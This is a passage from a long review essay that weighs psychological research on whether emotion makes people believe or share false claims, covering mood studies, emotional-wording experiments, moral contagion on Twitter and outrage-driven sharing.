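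Graf, Donath and colleagues (2024), in *The Associations Between Discrete Emotions and Political Learning*, tested this by combining the results of earlier studies. They found 66 publications, 36 of which reported results they could combine. "Learning" here includes acquiring political knowledge, looking for political information, paying attention to politics and discussing it. The table gives the average correlations between learning and three emotions, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

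| Emotion | Studies measuring both at one time | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.06 (0.01 to 0.12) | 0.11 (0.03 to 0.19) |
| Anxiety | 0.03 (−0.02 to 0.07) | 0.06 (−0.04 to 0.15) |
| Enthusiasm | 0.10 (0.01 to 0.19) | 0.00 (−0.06 to 0.07) |

Angry people learned slightly more, and anxiety had no significant association with learning. Affective intelligence theory predicts the reverse. But all the correlations are tiny. Even the largest for anger, 0.11, corresponds to only about 1% of the variation in learning.

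The results also don't show that anger is better for learning than anxiety, since the confidence intervals overlap. Graf and colleagues found signs that small studies with positive results for anxiety were missing from their data, and they say that correcting for this could make the estimate for anxiety as high as the one for anger. Cause and effect are also uncertain, because 62% of the results in the experimental studies relied on the emotions people reported after the manipulation. People who follow politics closely may both get angrier and learn more, which would produce a correlation even if anger had no effect on learning.

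A supporter of the theory could reply that these studies mostly measured how much people engaged with politics, and that angry people might read a great deal while looking only for arguments that support their side. Some of the studies found that anger was associated with more attention specifically to information people already agreed with. So anger might entrench people's views, as the theory holds, without making them read less.

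Funck and Lau, in *A Meta‐Analytic Assessment of the Effects of Emotions on Political Information Search*, also cast doubt on the theory's claim about anxiety. When people reported their own searches for information, anger, anxiety and enthusiasm were all weakly linked to searching more. When researchers measured the searches objectively, the links with anxiety and enthusiasm disappeared. Anxious people may therefore overestimate how much they search.

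Funck and Lau also found little reliable evidence that emotions changed whether voters relied on heuristics or on evidence. This finding matters more for influence operations than the results on searching, because the standard account depends on emotion pushing people from evidence towards heuristics. But their evidence comes from studies of voting decisions, and a voter choosing between candidates has more time to think than someone looking at a single post.

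*Úzkost a hněv v politické psychologii*, Mužík's Czech review of research on anxiety and anger, is more favorable to affective intelligence theory and concludes that most findings fit it. Many individual studies can find effects in the direction the theory predicts even when the average effect is close to zero. Based on the effect sizes that Graf and colleagues report, an operator who makes people anxious or angry should not expect a large change in how much they learn.

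### Could emotion start reflection?

All of this assumes that a person would have reflected without the emotion, but most of the time people have no reason to. They see far more claims than they could ever check, so something has to make them stop at one. According to a long line of research that Lerner and Keltner draw on, emotions do this by interrupting what a person is doing and directing their attention, memory and judgement to the problem at hand. A parent who is worried to read that a local school is closing may telephone the school, while one who feels nothing will scroll past.

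On this view, removing emotion would make people less reflective. The neurologist Antonio Damasio described patients with damage to the front of the brain who showed little emotion and made disastrous decisions about work and money, even though they still did well on intelligence tests. The injuries may have affected more than emotion, but the cases are hard to reconcile with the idea that people think best with as little emotion as possible.

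*Does anxiety increase policy learning?* reports an experiment on local elected officials from all 26 Swiss cantons, in which some officials saw anxiety-inducing images alongside information about a policy. Those who saw the images learned more from the information. *Can Sadness Be Good for You?* (2014) similarly argues that sadness prompts ways of thinking that suit demanding social situations.

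This view has a weakness when applied to influence operations, because the operator helps choose what people feel strongly about. Voters who become anxious about an invented crime wave might check the story carefully and find that it is false, but only after spending the evening thinking about crime. The Swiss officials also received reliable information with the images, whereas someone who searches for more about a false story may find only other copies of it.

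### Are there really two kinds of thinking?

David Melnikoff and John Bargh argued in 2018 that the division between intuitive and reflective thinking is a myth. Psychologists describe intuitive thinking as unconscious, unintentional, efficient and uncontrollable, and reflective thinking as the opposite in every respect. If there were two types, these features should occur together, but Melnikoff and Bargh found no good evidence that they do. For example, an experienced typist intends to write a word but hits the keys with hardly any effort or awareness.

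Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich had answered similar criticisms in 2013. They agreed that many features used to distinguish the two types of thinking, such as speed, tend to go with one type but don't define it. They also rejected the idea that intuition is always wrong and reflection always right. They defined reflective thinking by its use of working memory, the limited store of information a person can hold in mind at once, which intuitive thinking doesn't need. Working memory lets someone imagine that a claim is false while still feeling that it is true. This definition doesn't require the other features to occur together, so much of Melnikoff and Bargh's criticism doesn't apply to it.

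Wim De Neys and Bence Bago gave people puzzles such as the bat-and-ball problem, and made them answer at once while also remembering a pattern of dots. Participants could then think again and change their answer. Many who ended with the right answer had already given it the first time, before they had a chance to reflect. De Neys concludes that people can have sound logical intuitions, and that they begin to deliberate when two intuitions conflict. On that view, emotion might prevent reflection by making one intuition so strong that the person never notices a conflict.

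The standard account requires only that emotion reduces effortful checking and that this checking would have improved people's judgement. De Neys's results make the second claim less certain, since someone with good intuitions may lose little by not checking.

### What each theory predicts

Anger and anxiety make the most useful comparison in an experiment. Both are unpleasant and high in arousal, so theories based on pleasantness or intensity predict similar effects, while theories based on appraisals or threat predict opposite ones. Joy is also worth testing, because if cheerful people check claims less than worried ones, the problem can't simply be that negative emotion stops people thinking. Experiments with false news have to test these predictions one emotion at a time.

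The table shows how each theory predicts each emotion will affect reflection. Several entries are extrapolations, because most of the theorists had only one or two of these emotions in mind.

| Theory | Anger | Anxiety | Sadness | Joy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic affect | Biased towards the negative | Biased towards the negative | Biased towards the negative | Biased towards the positive |
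| Feelings as evidence | More | More | More | Less |
| Visceral influences | Less, if intense | Less, if intense | Less, if intense | Less, if intense |
| Persuasion models | Less, if it distracts people or makes them confident | More if it motivates, less if it distracts | More, unless it uses up attention | Less |
| Appraisals | Less, because people feel certain | More, because people feel uncertain | Little change | Less, because people feel certain |
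| Affective intelligence | Less, as people defend existing views | More, as people look for information | No clear prediction | Less, as people follow their habits |

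## Does emotion make people believe false claims?

Researchers have studied emotion and belief by measuring people's moods, recording their reactions to headlines, telling them to judge with their feelings, and rewriting claims in more emotional language. The results seem to contradict each other. In several studies, people who felt strong emotions believed more false claims, but people believed a false claim less when researchers worded it more emotionally.

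The American Psychological Association's *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* lists emotion among the causes of belief in misinformation. It cites experiments in which "induced emotional states were associated with increased belief in false news". But most of the evidence comes from studies that didn't induce emotions in participants.

### Mood before reading

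Martel, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Reliance on emotion promotes belief in fake news*, recruited 409 people through Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs and asked them how strongly they felt each of 20 emotions at that moment. The participants then rated the accuracy of 20 political headlines, half of them fake, on a scale from 1 to 4.

People who reported stronger feelings rated the fake headlines higher. In the study's statistical model, the average rating of fake headlines rose from 1.50 for people with the lowest scores for negative feelings to 2.45 for those with the highest. Positive feelings such as excitement had a similar but weaker association. Ratings of real headlines hardly changed, so people with stronger feelings were worse at telling the two apart.

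The kind of emotion made little difference. Feeling hostile and feeling nervous were associated with about the same increase in belief, although several theories predict that anger and anxiety have opposite effects. The exceptions were feeling interested, alert, determined or attentive, none of which was associated with significantly worse discernment.

Martel and colleagues use these exceptions to argue that careless participants did not produce the result, but careless answers could produce the same pattern. Someone who clicks at random will get middling scores on everything. A middling score is high for "ashamed" or "scared" and for belief in a fake headline, so random clicking would make strong feelings and false beliefs appear to go together. It would not raise scores for "attentive", because most people taking a survey probably say they are fairly attentive anyway. The correlation may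 therefore partly reflect how people fill in questionnaires.

In the American study, 16 of the 20 emotions were associated with worse discernment. Lühring and colleagues expected the same pattern in Austria and registered that prediction before they saw their data, but none of the emotions was associated with worse discernment there. Austrian participants who felt jittery or afraid did believe false items slightly more, and those who felt inspired were better at telling true from false.

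Overall negative mood was weakly associated with belief in false items (p = 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 cut-off for statistical significance), but the association disappeared when the researchers added six more emotions to the score. They also estimated each person's arousal by weighting the emotions by how activating they are. Arousal didn't predict discernment either, which counts against the view that highly activating emotions are especially harmful.

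The Austrian study was not an exact repeat. Its headlines were about Covid-19, not American politics. Psychology students recruited the participants, about 69% of whom placed themselves on the left or centre-left. Participants also reported how they had felt over the past few days. Lühring and colleagues think people partly rely on their current mood when they answer such a question, and argue that their preregistered test should count for more than an exploratory one. That is reasonable, but somebody who was furious during the survey could still have reported feeling calm over the past few days, so the study is a weak test of whether current mood matters.

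The two studies' results also differ less than a count of significant results suggests, because negative mood went with stronger belief in false items in both. If both rating scales are converted to run from 0 to 100, belief was about 5.7 points higher for each unit of negative mood in the American study and 1.6 points higher in the Austrian one.

A third set of data supports the American result. *Emotional language reduces belief in false claims* (Phillips, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that people in a more negative mood believed false claims more in both of the experiments that tested this, each with about 1,000 participants. But those experiments contained no true claims, so a bad mood might have made people worse at telling true from false or more willing to believe any claim.

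None of these studies changed anyone's mood. A person who distrusts the government may be upset more often and also find fake headlines about politicians more plausible, even if being upset has no effect on their judgement.

### Telling people to rely on emotion

To test whether emotion causes people to believe false claims, Martel and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,884 people in total. They told one group, "Please assess the news headlines by relying on emotion, rather than reason." They told another group to rely on reason, and in three of the experiments a control group received neither instruction. Participants then rated headlines from 1, "definitely false", to 6, "definitely true".

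| Instruction | Average rating of fake headlines | Gap between real and fake headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Rely on emotion | 2.32 | 1.21 |
| No such instruction | 2.20 | 1.31 |
| Rely on reason | 2.23 | 1.32 |

Telling people to rely on emotion raised their accuracy ratings of fake headlines by 0.12 points compared with the control group. Martel and colleagues describe this as a 10% increase in belief, because the average rose from 1.20 to 1.32 points above the bottom of the scale. The increase was 2.4% of the scale's full length. Even people told to rely on emotion rated fake headlines as probably false on average.

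The effect on discernment is less certain. The gap in belief between real and fake headlines was about 8% smaller in the emotion group than in the control group. The emotion group differed significantly from each of the other two groups (p = 0.048 and p = 0.031), but the test for any difference among all three groups was not significant (p = 0.069).

Telling people to use reason had no effect compared with giving them no instruction. One explanation is that people given no instruction were already using reason, since they reported relying on it far more than on emotion. The instruction also didn't make people more likely to believe fake headlines that suited their politics, which it should have done if reasoning mainly helps partisans defend their side.

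These experiments gave people instructions for judging headlines but didn't make them emotional. A calm participant could follow the emotion instruction by going with whatever slight feeling a headline gave them. The experiments are therefore a fair test of the theory that people use feelings as evidence, but a poor test of whether rage or panic stops people thinking. Phillips and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2020 paper, later blurred this distinction by describing that paper as having induced "an emotional state".

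Martel and colleagues acknowledge that the instruction was also blunt enough for participants to guess what the researchers expected. People who have just read that emotion leads to good decisions may give higher ratings to please the experimenter.

The researchers had preregistered an analysis plan for each experiment, but later decided that the planned method could bias the results. They switched to a better method and pooled the four experiments, so none of the published analyses was preregistered. However, they chose to pool the data only after deciding to run no more experiments, which reduces the risk that they stopped collecting data when the result looked good.

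The pooled effect may be real, but it is small and did not appear in every experiment. The fourth, with 1,175 people from a panel more representative of the American population, found essentially no effect. Its participants followed the instructions less well, which might explain the result, and its estimate was not significantly different from the pooled one.

### Reactions to the headline

A person's mood before reading may have nothing to do with the news, whereas an influence operation is supposed to work through the emotion its message provokes. Bago, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2022) measured that emotion more directly in *Emotion may predict susceptibility to fake news*. They showed 998 people 16 political headlines each and asked whether each headline described a real event. Participants also reported their emotional responses by choosing from emojis for anger, disgust, fear, happiness,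 sadness and surprise.

People reported at least one emotion for 69% of the headlines. Fake headlines were no more likely than real ones to provoke a reaction. But people were much more likely to believe a headline when they reported an emotion. The odds that they would call a real headline true were about 3.3 times as high as when they reported none, and for fake headlines the odds were about 4.2 times as high.

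In signal detection terms, most of this difference reflects a lower threshold for believing any headline, real or fake. Discernment was also somewhat worse, because belief increased more for fake headlines. Bago and colleagues warn that this could be an artefact, since people already believed most of the real headlines, which left less room for an increase.

The correlation could also arise without emotion affecting belief, because people react more strongly to things they believe. A parent who thinks a report of poisoned tap water is made up has little reason to be frightened by it.

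#### Anger at a lie

Anger was an exception. When people felt angry at a headline that went against their politics, they were better at telling whether it was true. Appraisal theories predict the opposite, because according to them anger reduces reflection.

Free-text answers in the Austrian survey suggest that many people who reacted angrily to false items did so because they recognised them as false. Lühring and colleagues asked participants to write down their first thought after each item. Words expressing anger made up 3.7% of what participants wrote about false items and 1.1% of what they wrote about true ones. The words most typical of reactions to false items included the German for "bullshit", "nonsense" and "fake".

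Others were angry for the opposite reason. The people best and worst at recognising false items both reported more anger at them than people in between. Participants who held more misconceptions about Covid-19 were also angrier at *real* news. This analysis was exploratory, and allowing for a curved relationship explained only about 2% more of the variation in anger. Still, it shows why influence operators would find angry reactions to a fake story hard to interpret, since some come from people who recognised it as false.

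The more anxious a false item made the Austrian participants, the more accurate they thought it was. This doesn't fit the idea that anxiety prompts people to check claims, but we would expect it if people are frightened mainly by things they believe. Bago and colleagues found no significant association between fear and discernment.

The results for anger also vary between countries. Bago and colleagues cite research on Covid-19 in which anger was associated with worse discernment in South Korea and with less belief overall in Nigeria. Whether culture or the subject of the news explains the difference, the American result may not apply everywhere.

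#### Emotion on people's faces

In *Sad but true*, Halko, Halonen and colleagues (2026) had 62 people in a laboratory in Finland each read 32 statements about subjects such as immigration, taxes and climate policy. The researchers had written the false statements by altering details in true ones. Asking people about their emotions can change what they feel, so the researchers instead used software to estimate emotions from video of participants' faces as they read, and sensors to record their heart rate and skin conductance.

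People trusted a statement slightly more when their faces showed more anger or sadness. An increase of one standard deviation in either expression was associated with a rise in trust of about 1 to 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. By comparison, people trusted true statements about 12 points more than false ones. The association with anger and sadness was not significantly different for true and false statements, so people showing these emotions seem to have been slightly more willing to trust statements in general, but no worse at telling true statements from false ones.

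The physical measurements did not improve the prediction of trust. A model based only on whether the statement was true, which political side it favoured and how conservative the participant was predicted high or low trust with a score of 0.603, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the facial, heart and skin measurements added, the score was 0.593. The facial software could mistake one state for another, since people often frown when they concentrate. But if emotional reactions strongly controlled what these people believed, the measurements should have improved the prediction.

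### Telling people to control their feelings

If emotion makes people worse at judging headlines, reducing it should help. Bago and colleagues tested this in three further experiments. In the first, with 1,007 people, they told one group to suppress their emotions by not letting any feelings show. They told another to adopt a "detached and unemotional attitude", a technique psychologists call reappraisal. A control group received neither instruction.

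In the planned comparison, discernment did not improve significantly (p = 0.08). An unplanned comparison suggested that suppression might help a little (p = 0.02), so the researchers repeated that part of the experiment twice, with about 3,000 people each time. This gave them a more than 90% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one they had seen.

They found no effect in either experiment. In the last one, they used headlines that had scored high for anger, anxiety or humour in earlier research, and showed the suppression instruction above each one. When they combined the suppression data from all three experiments (6,702 people), the estimated effect on discernment was close to zero.

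These experiments are good evidence that telling people to hide their feelings does not help them recognise fake news, but much weaker evidence that emotion has no effect on judgement. The researchers never checked whether the instructions made people feel less. The suppression instruction was to behave so that an observer would not know the participant was feeling anything, which someone can do while furious. The reappraisal instruction was to feel less emotion, but only 338 people received it.

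Paying attention to one's own feelings might also distract from the headline, which could cancel out any benefit. Bago and colleagues considered another possibility, that reducing anger could have worsened discernment while reducing other emotions improved it, since anger had been associated with better discernment. But for the headlines that made people angriest, the instructions did not worsen discernment, and in an unplanned analysis they slightly improved it when the headline suited the person's politics.

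Experiments of this size would probably have detected an effect if the instructions had substantially reduced emotion and emotion had a large effect on discernment. They detected none, but because they did not measure what people felt, there is no way to know whether the instructions failed to change people's emotions or changed them without affecting judgement.

### Making people angry

Greenstein and Franklin (2020), in *Anger Increases Susceptibility to Misinformation*, did provoke an emotion. Students at Stony Brook University watched eight minutes of a romantic comedy. Some then spent 12 minutes with a rude, disorganised experimenter who insulted and interrupted them and gave them unnecessary work. The others spent that time with a polite experimenter.

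The students then answered questions about the film, and some of the questions included false details in passing. For example, students might be asked what a waiter with a goatee said, when the waiter had no goatee. Next, students in the anger group wrote about a time somebody had made them angry, while the others wrote about going to a museum. Finally, all the students took a surprise test on which details came from the film and which had appeared only in the questions.

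Of the 72 students in the final analysis, the angry ones were more likely than the calm ones to say that false details had been in the film (p = 0.041), but they remembered the true details equally well. A general tendency to say yes would have affected both kinds of detail, so this looks like a loss of discernment, as the standard account predicts.

The angry students also answered faster and with more confidence. More confident students were more accurate in the calm group but less accurate in the angry group. Each group had only 36 students, so this reversal needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

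Anger increased students' acceptance of false details that had nothing to do with dating as much as it increased their acceptance of false details that fit a typical date, such as a goodnight kiss. Greenstein and Franklin had expected a larger increase for the typical details if anger made people use mental shortcuts. Anger may have made the students less critical in general, but the experiment does not show that it made them rely on stereotypes or expectations.

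This experiment is the clearest evidence here that provoking an emotion can make people accept falsehoods. But it tested memory for unimportant details in a film, and the students had no reason to doubt those details when they read the questions. Somebody who sees a political claim on social media can ask who posted it and whether it is plausible. The experimenter, not the false information, also made the students angry, so their anger was closer to a bad mood than to outrage at a post.

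In an experiment on political claims, Weeks (*Emotions, Partisanship, and Misperceptions*, 2015) found that anger encouraged people to judge uncorrected misinformation in line with their party, while anxiety sometimes made their initial beliefs less partisan. However, Martel and colleagues looked for this contrast between anger and anxiety in their mood study and did not find it.

### Emotional wording

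Many accounts of influence operations assume that emotional language makes a falsehood more convincing. This is hard to test by comparing existing posts, because emotional posts tend to make different claims from neutral ones. A report of a murdered child will be more emotional than a report of a late train, whatever the wording. Phillips and colleagues therefore wrote a neutral and an emotional version of the same claim. To illustrate, "The council has voted to close the library" might become "Heartless council rips library away from our children."

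They ran two experiments using only false claims, and reanalysed an earlier one that had used 32 pairs of headlines, some true and some false. The figures for the two new experiments are for people who had not seen a fact-check.

| Experiment | People | Rating scale | Effect of emotional wording on false claims | Effect on true claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,005 | 1 to 5 | −0.33 points | Not tested |
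| Second | 1,002 | 1 to 5 | −0.36 points | Not tested |
| Third | 509 | 1 to 6 | −0.35 points | −0.14 points |

In all three experiments, emotional wording made people believe false claims *less*. The paper also gives percentage reductions in belief of 4.1%, 9.8% and 7.5%. The figures for the first two experiments seem to include people who had already seen a fact-check, which left less room for their belief to fall.

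In the third experiment, emotional wording reduced belief in false headlines 2.5 times as much as belief in true ones, so it improved discernment. But participants saw equal numbers of each, and most people encounter far more true claims than false ones. If true claims outnumber false ones by more than 2.5 to 1, emotional wording will, in total, reduce belief in true claims more than belief in false ones. A news outlet that reports a real disaster in dramatic language may therefore lose some of its readers' trust.

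Phillips and colleagues suggest that readers take emotional language as a sign that a source is unreliable. If so, people do this without training, which is relevant to programmes that teach them to watch for emotional manipulation.

#### Variation between claims

The effect of emotional wording varied widely from claim to claim. When Phillips and colleagues analysed each of the 45 claims separately and combined the results, emotional wording lowered belief by 0.22 points on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.27 across claims. If the effects follow a bell curve, emotional wording would raise belief for roughly one claim in five.

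The researchers didn't have enough claims to work out which ones benefit or why. An influence operator might not need to know, because someone who posts hundreds of messages could try several versions of each and repeat whichever worked. An average over claims that researchers chose may therefore underestimate what a persistent operator could achieve.

#### Wording and feeling

The emotional versions did not always make people feel more emotion. Before the second experiment, the researchers asked other people to rate the emotion in each version, then used five pairs whose versions differed significantly in negative emotion and five whose versions did not.

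The paper's results and discussion sections are inconsistent. According to the results, emotional wording had a 66.6% smaller effect on belief for the pairs that differed more in the emotion they evoked. According to the discussion, those pairs "were associated with increased skepticism", if anything. The reported coefficient is 0.16, which supports the results section because a positive coefficient offsets part of the reduction in belief.

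If the results section is right, people distrusted emotional wording most when it didn't make them feel much. If so, feeling an emotion may have partly offset that distrust, which would fit the finding that people who react emotionally to a headline are readier to believe it. This is only tentative evidence, because with five pairs in each group, the claims could have differed in many other ways. The preliminary ratings also mixed up felt and communicated emotion, because people were asked how the statement made them feel but told to rate how much emotion it communicated.

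The results on mood are better evidence that emotional wording and feelings can have opposite effects. In the same two experiments where emotional wording lowered belief, people in a more negative mood believed the claims more. Emotional wording had about the same effect on them as on everyone else.

#### Community Notes

People in these experiments knew they were judging accuracy, which may have made them unusually suspicious. To see whether emotional language has a similar effect outside a survey, Phillips and colleagues examined 58,358 Community Notes, which are corrections or explanations that users of the social network X attach to other people's posts. Other users rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful.

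Users rated emotional notes as less helpful. Software scored how negative each note's language was, and the predicted chance of a "helpful" rating was 63% for notes near the bottom of the range and 49% for notes near the top. The chance also fell with more positive language, but only from 58% to 54%.

This supports the experiments less than it might seem to, because rating a note as helpful is not the same as believing it. Users may prefer corrections that sound neutral. The notes also made different claims, a weakness the experiments were designed to remove.

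The posts that the notes were attached to, by contrast, got more attention when their language was more emotional. Posts with a high level of negative language had an expected 14,057 likes and 3,047 reposts, compared with 12,185 likes and 2,281 reposts for posts with a low level. Emotional language may help a post spread even if it makes readers trust the post less, although these figures can't show that the language caused the extra reposts.

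### Can all of these results be true?

The findings conflict only if mood, reactions, wording and instructions all count as the same "emotion". The table puts most of the findings on a common scale from 0 to 100. The mood figures are for one unit of negative mood, which is roughly one standard deviation, and the facial expression figures are for one standard deviation of anger or sadness.

| What changed | Belief in false claims | Belief in true claims |
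|---|---|---|
| More negative mood, Martel and colleagues | Up 5.7 | Down 0.7 |
| More negative mood, Lühring and colleagues | Up 1.6 | Up 0.7 |
| Instruction to rely on emotion, Martel and colleagues | Up 2.4 | Up 0.4 |
| Angrier or sadder expression, Halko and colleagues | Up 1 to 1.5 | Up 1 to 1.5 |
| Emotional wording, third experiment, Phillips and colleagues | Down 7.0 | Down 2.8 |

The changes for true claims in the mood and instruction rows are too small to distinguish from zero. The rows also involve different amounts of emotion, and only the instruction and the wording were assigned at random. Even so, no result in the table is large enough to suggest that emotion stops most people from telling true claims from false ones.

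Mood correlates inconsistently with belief in false claims, and nobody has shown that it causes that belief. Emotional reactions to headlines are associated with greater belief in both true and false ones, although anger can also mean that someone has spotted a lie. Telling people to rely on emotion slightly raises their belief in fake news, at least among those who follow the instruction. Emotional wording usually makes people believe a claim less.

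The voter who sees a fake video of an actor accusing a candidate could experience all these effects at once. The voter might already be in a bad mood, distrust the shrill caption, and still feel angry enough at the accusation to take it seriously. An operator might be believed more by making a shocking claim in sober language, since the claim can provoke emotion without wording that makes readers suspicious. None of these studies tested that combination directly.

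## Does emotion make people share claims without judging them?

People often share claims that they would call false if asked. *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* (Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments in which Americans were far worse at telling true claims about Covid-19 from false ones when deciding what to share than when rating accuracy. *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* describes the same gap in several experiments. Whether a headline suits people's party predicts what they would share much better than whether it is true, but truth matters far more than party when they rate accuracy.

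Some of this gap comes from how researchers word their questions. Accuracy questions have typically begun "to the best of your knowledge", while sharing questions have asked whether people "would consider" sharing the claim. Bell and Buchner (2024), in *Question framing affects accurate-inaccurate discrimination in responses to sharing questions*, found that people distinguished better between true and false claims when the sharing question also began "to the best of your knowledge".

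People can also have reasons to share a claim they doubt. *No one is immune to misinformation* reports a survey of subscribers to a fact-checking newsletter, who presumably care about accuracy more than most people. Asked why they had shared information they were unsure about, 38% said they wanted a second opinion, 37% said it seemed interesting and 12% said it was entertaining. Emotion could therefore make a claim spread without making anyone believe it.

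### Moral and emotional words on Twitter

The best-known field evidence comes from *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (2017). Brady, Wills and colleagues collected 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They used word lists to count purely moral words, purely emotional words and words that are both, such as "hate". They then tested whether each kind of word predicted how often people retweeted a message.

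Each additional moral-emotional word was associated with 19% more retweets for gun control, 17% more for same-sex marriage and 24% more for climate change. Purely emotional words made no difference for gun control, but were associated with 15% more retweets for same-sex marriage and 8% more for climate change. Purely moral words made a difference only for climate change, and it was only 4%. An increase of about 20% is smaller than it sounds, because at least 70% of the tweets on each subject got no retweets.

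Arousal only partly explains which emotions went with more retweets. Words expressing sadness, which is low in arousal, went with 27% fewer retweets on average. But angry words went with more retweets for climate change and fewer for same-sex marriage, and words expressing disgust had no significant association with retweets. Most people tweeting about same-sex marriage at the time were celebrating. In those tweets, each positive moral-emotional word went with 92% more retweets and each negative one with 13% fewer. Similarly, *The Asymmetric Influence of Emotion in the Sharing of COVID-19 Science* found that positive words, but not negative ones, predicted more retweets of Covid-19 research. People seem to share emotion that suits the conversation, and that emotion isn't always anger.

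Moral-emotional language also spread further among people who shared the politics of the tweet's author than among people who didn't. The difference was 20% for gun control and 34% for climate change, but was not significant for same-sex marriage. These figures don't measure what readers felt or whether the tweets were true.

#### The letters X, Y and Z

In *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021) reanalysed the original data and got the same results. They then applied the method to six other sets of tweets and, for comparison, tested an absurd theory that people retweet messages because they contain the letters X, Y and Z.

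| Subject of tweets | Number of tweets | Change in sharing per moral-emotional word | Change in sharing per X, Y or Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 | 172,697 | +15% | +8% |
| #MeToo | 151,035 | −9% | +13% |
| Mueller report | 39,068 | +28% | +12% |
| 2016 US election | 8,233 | +2% (not significant) | +1% |
| Brexit result | 5,660 | −11% (not significant) | 0% |
| Women's March | 3,778 | +1% (not significant) | −11% |

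Moral-emotional words predicted more sharing in only two of the six sets. In one of those, the Covid-19 tweets, the association disappeared when Burton and colleagues accounted for factors such as the user's follower count. The three letters predicted more sharing in four sets. It is implausible that the letters cause retweets, so a significant result in a huge collection of tweets is poor evidence that moral-emotional words cause them.

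Researchers also have to make many debatable choices when they analyse tweets, such as whether to leave out the ten most popular messages. Burton and colleagues analysed their three largest sets of tweets using every combination of several reasonable choices. Depending on the choices and the tweets' subject, moral-emotional words appeared to increase sharing, reduce it or make no difference.

Some of the six sets were weak tests, however. The Brexit and Women's March sets were small enough that their results are compatible with a 12% increase per word. The election set contained only tweets with more than 1,000 retweets, so it can't show how widely retweeted tweets differ from those nobody retweets. The #MeToo tweets are the clearest counterexample.

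Members of the original team replied with more data in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (Brady, Rathje and colleagues, 2025). They repeated the study with 849,266 tweets, using an analysis plan registered in advance, and found 15% more sharing per moral-emotional word. They also combined 27 studies from five laboratories, covering 4.8 million messages, and found an average increase of 12% (95% confidence interval 6% to 19%).

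This largely settles whether the association exists on average, and suggests that the first estimate was somewhat high. But more observational data of the same kind can't show whether the words cause the sharing. For example, people may choose moral-emotional words when they write about events that would have spread anyway.

Scientific American describes a laboratory experiment in which people watched a rapid stream of invented tweets. Moral, emotional and moral-emotional words all caught their attention more than neutral words did. Attention could be the first step towards sharing, but it can't be the whole explanation, because purely moral words also caught attention and hardly predicted retweets.

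### Negative headlines

Experiments by Upworthy, an American website famous for clickbait, come closer to showing cause and effect. Its editors wrote several headlines for the same story, and the site showed each visitor one at random. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analysed 12,448 of these experiments, which recorded about 205 million headline views and 2.8 million clicks.

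In a headline of average length (about 15 words), each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. The average click rate was 1.39%, so one negative word would add about three clicks for every 10,000 times the headline appeared. Upworthy could profit from that at its scale, but the effect on any one reader is tiny.

The site randomised whole headlines rather than single words, so a more negative headline could also have been more specific or more mysterious. For example, one story did best with the headline "I Knew Which One She's Pick, But It Still Crushed Me", which contains the negative word "crushed" but also leaves out what happened.

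These experiments measured clicking rather than sharing. Someone who clicks on a headline is going to look at the story, while the standard account is about people who react without looking. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* reports a similar preference in sharing, but a preference for negative news doesn't show that people judge it less carefully.

### Outrage and unread links

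McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues (2024) studied this question more directly in *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online*, examining more than a million Facebook links and 44,529 tweets. Some of the data were articles that the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran influence operations in the United States, had posted, or other articles from the same websites. The researchers counted a link as misinformation if it came from a website that professional assessors rated low in quality. This method makes such a large study possible, but unreliable websites also publish true stories.

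Links from unreliable websites provoked more outrage than links from trustworthy ones. They got more "angry" reactions on Facebook, and on Twitter the odds that replies would contain outrage were 1.9 times as high on average. Posts that provoked outrage also got more shares, whichever kind of website they linked to. On Facebook this association was slightly stronger for unreliable websites in all three comparisons. On Twitter it was stronger for unreliable websites in two comparisons and for trustworthy ones in the third.

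A post that many people see will collect more angry replies and more shares, even if anger has no effect on sharing. On Facebook, the association remained after the researchers accounted for audience size, so audience size is less likely to explain it there.

#### Did outraged people share without reading?

According to the paper's abstract, users are more willing to share outrage-provoking misinformation "without reading it first". Facebook recorded how many times people shared each link without opening it, and links with more angry reactions had more of these shares. But the data were totals for each link, so they can't show that the users who clicked "angry" were the ones who shared without reading.

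The researchers also counted unread shares without testing whether they made up a larger fraction of all shares when links drew more anger. Suppose a calm link gets 100 shares, 60 of them unread, and an angry link gets 200 shares, 120 of them unread. The angry link has twice as many unread shares, but the unread fraction is 60% for both. Angry reactions had a weaker association with unread shares (coefficients of 0.31 to 0.63 for unreliable websites) than with shares overall (0.44 to 0.87). The two sets of coefficients may not be strictly comparable, but nothing in them suggests that outrage made people less likely to read before sharing.

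McLoughlin and colleagues found similar associations for all of Facebook's emotional reactions, including "love" and "sad". So if emotion does lead people to skip reading the article, outrage has no special role.

#### Outrage in an experiment

McLoughlin and colleagues also ran two experiments with headlines, each of which fact-checkers had rated true or false. In the first, 730 people said how likely they would be to share each headline. They were more willing to share headlines that provoked a lot of outrage (p = 0.003), and equally willing to share true and false ones. In the second, 745 other people rated true headlines as more accurate than false ones, and outrage had no significant effect on how well they told the two apart.

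The result on accuracy is imprecise. The estimated effect of outrage on discernment was 0.15, with a confidence interval from −0.38 to 0.68, while the average difference between ratings of true and false headlines was 0.65. Outrage could therefore have reduced discernment considerably, or improved it, without the experiment detecting the change. The experiment is better evidence that outrage makes people more willing to share, although headlines that provoke outrage also tend to describe more serious events.

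### Does thinking about sharing distract people?

People on social media constantly decide whether to share things, and making that decision could itself interfere with their judgement. Epstein, Sirlin and colleagues (2023), in *The Social Media Context Interferes with Truth Discernment*, showed 3,157 Americans true and false headlines about politics and Covid-19. They asked some people only whether each headline was accurate, and others also whether they would share it.

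People who were asked about sharing first were 35% worse at telling true headlines from false ones, according to MIT News' *On social media platforms, more sharing means less caring about accuracy*. Those asked after rating each headline's accuracy were 18% worse. They believed false headlines more and true headlines less.

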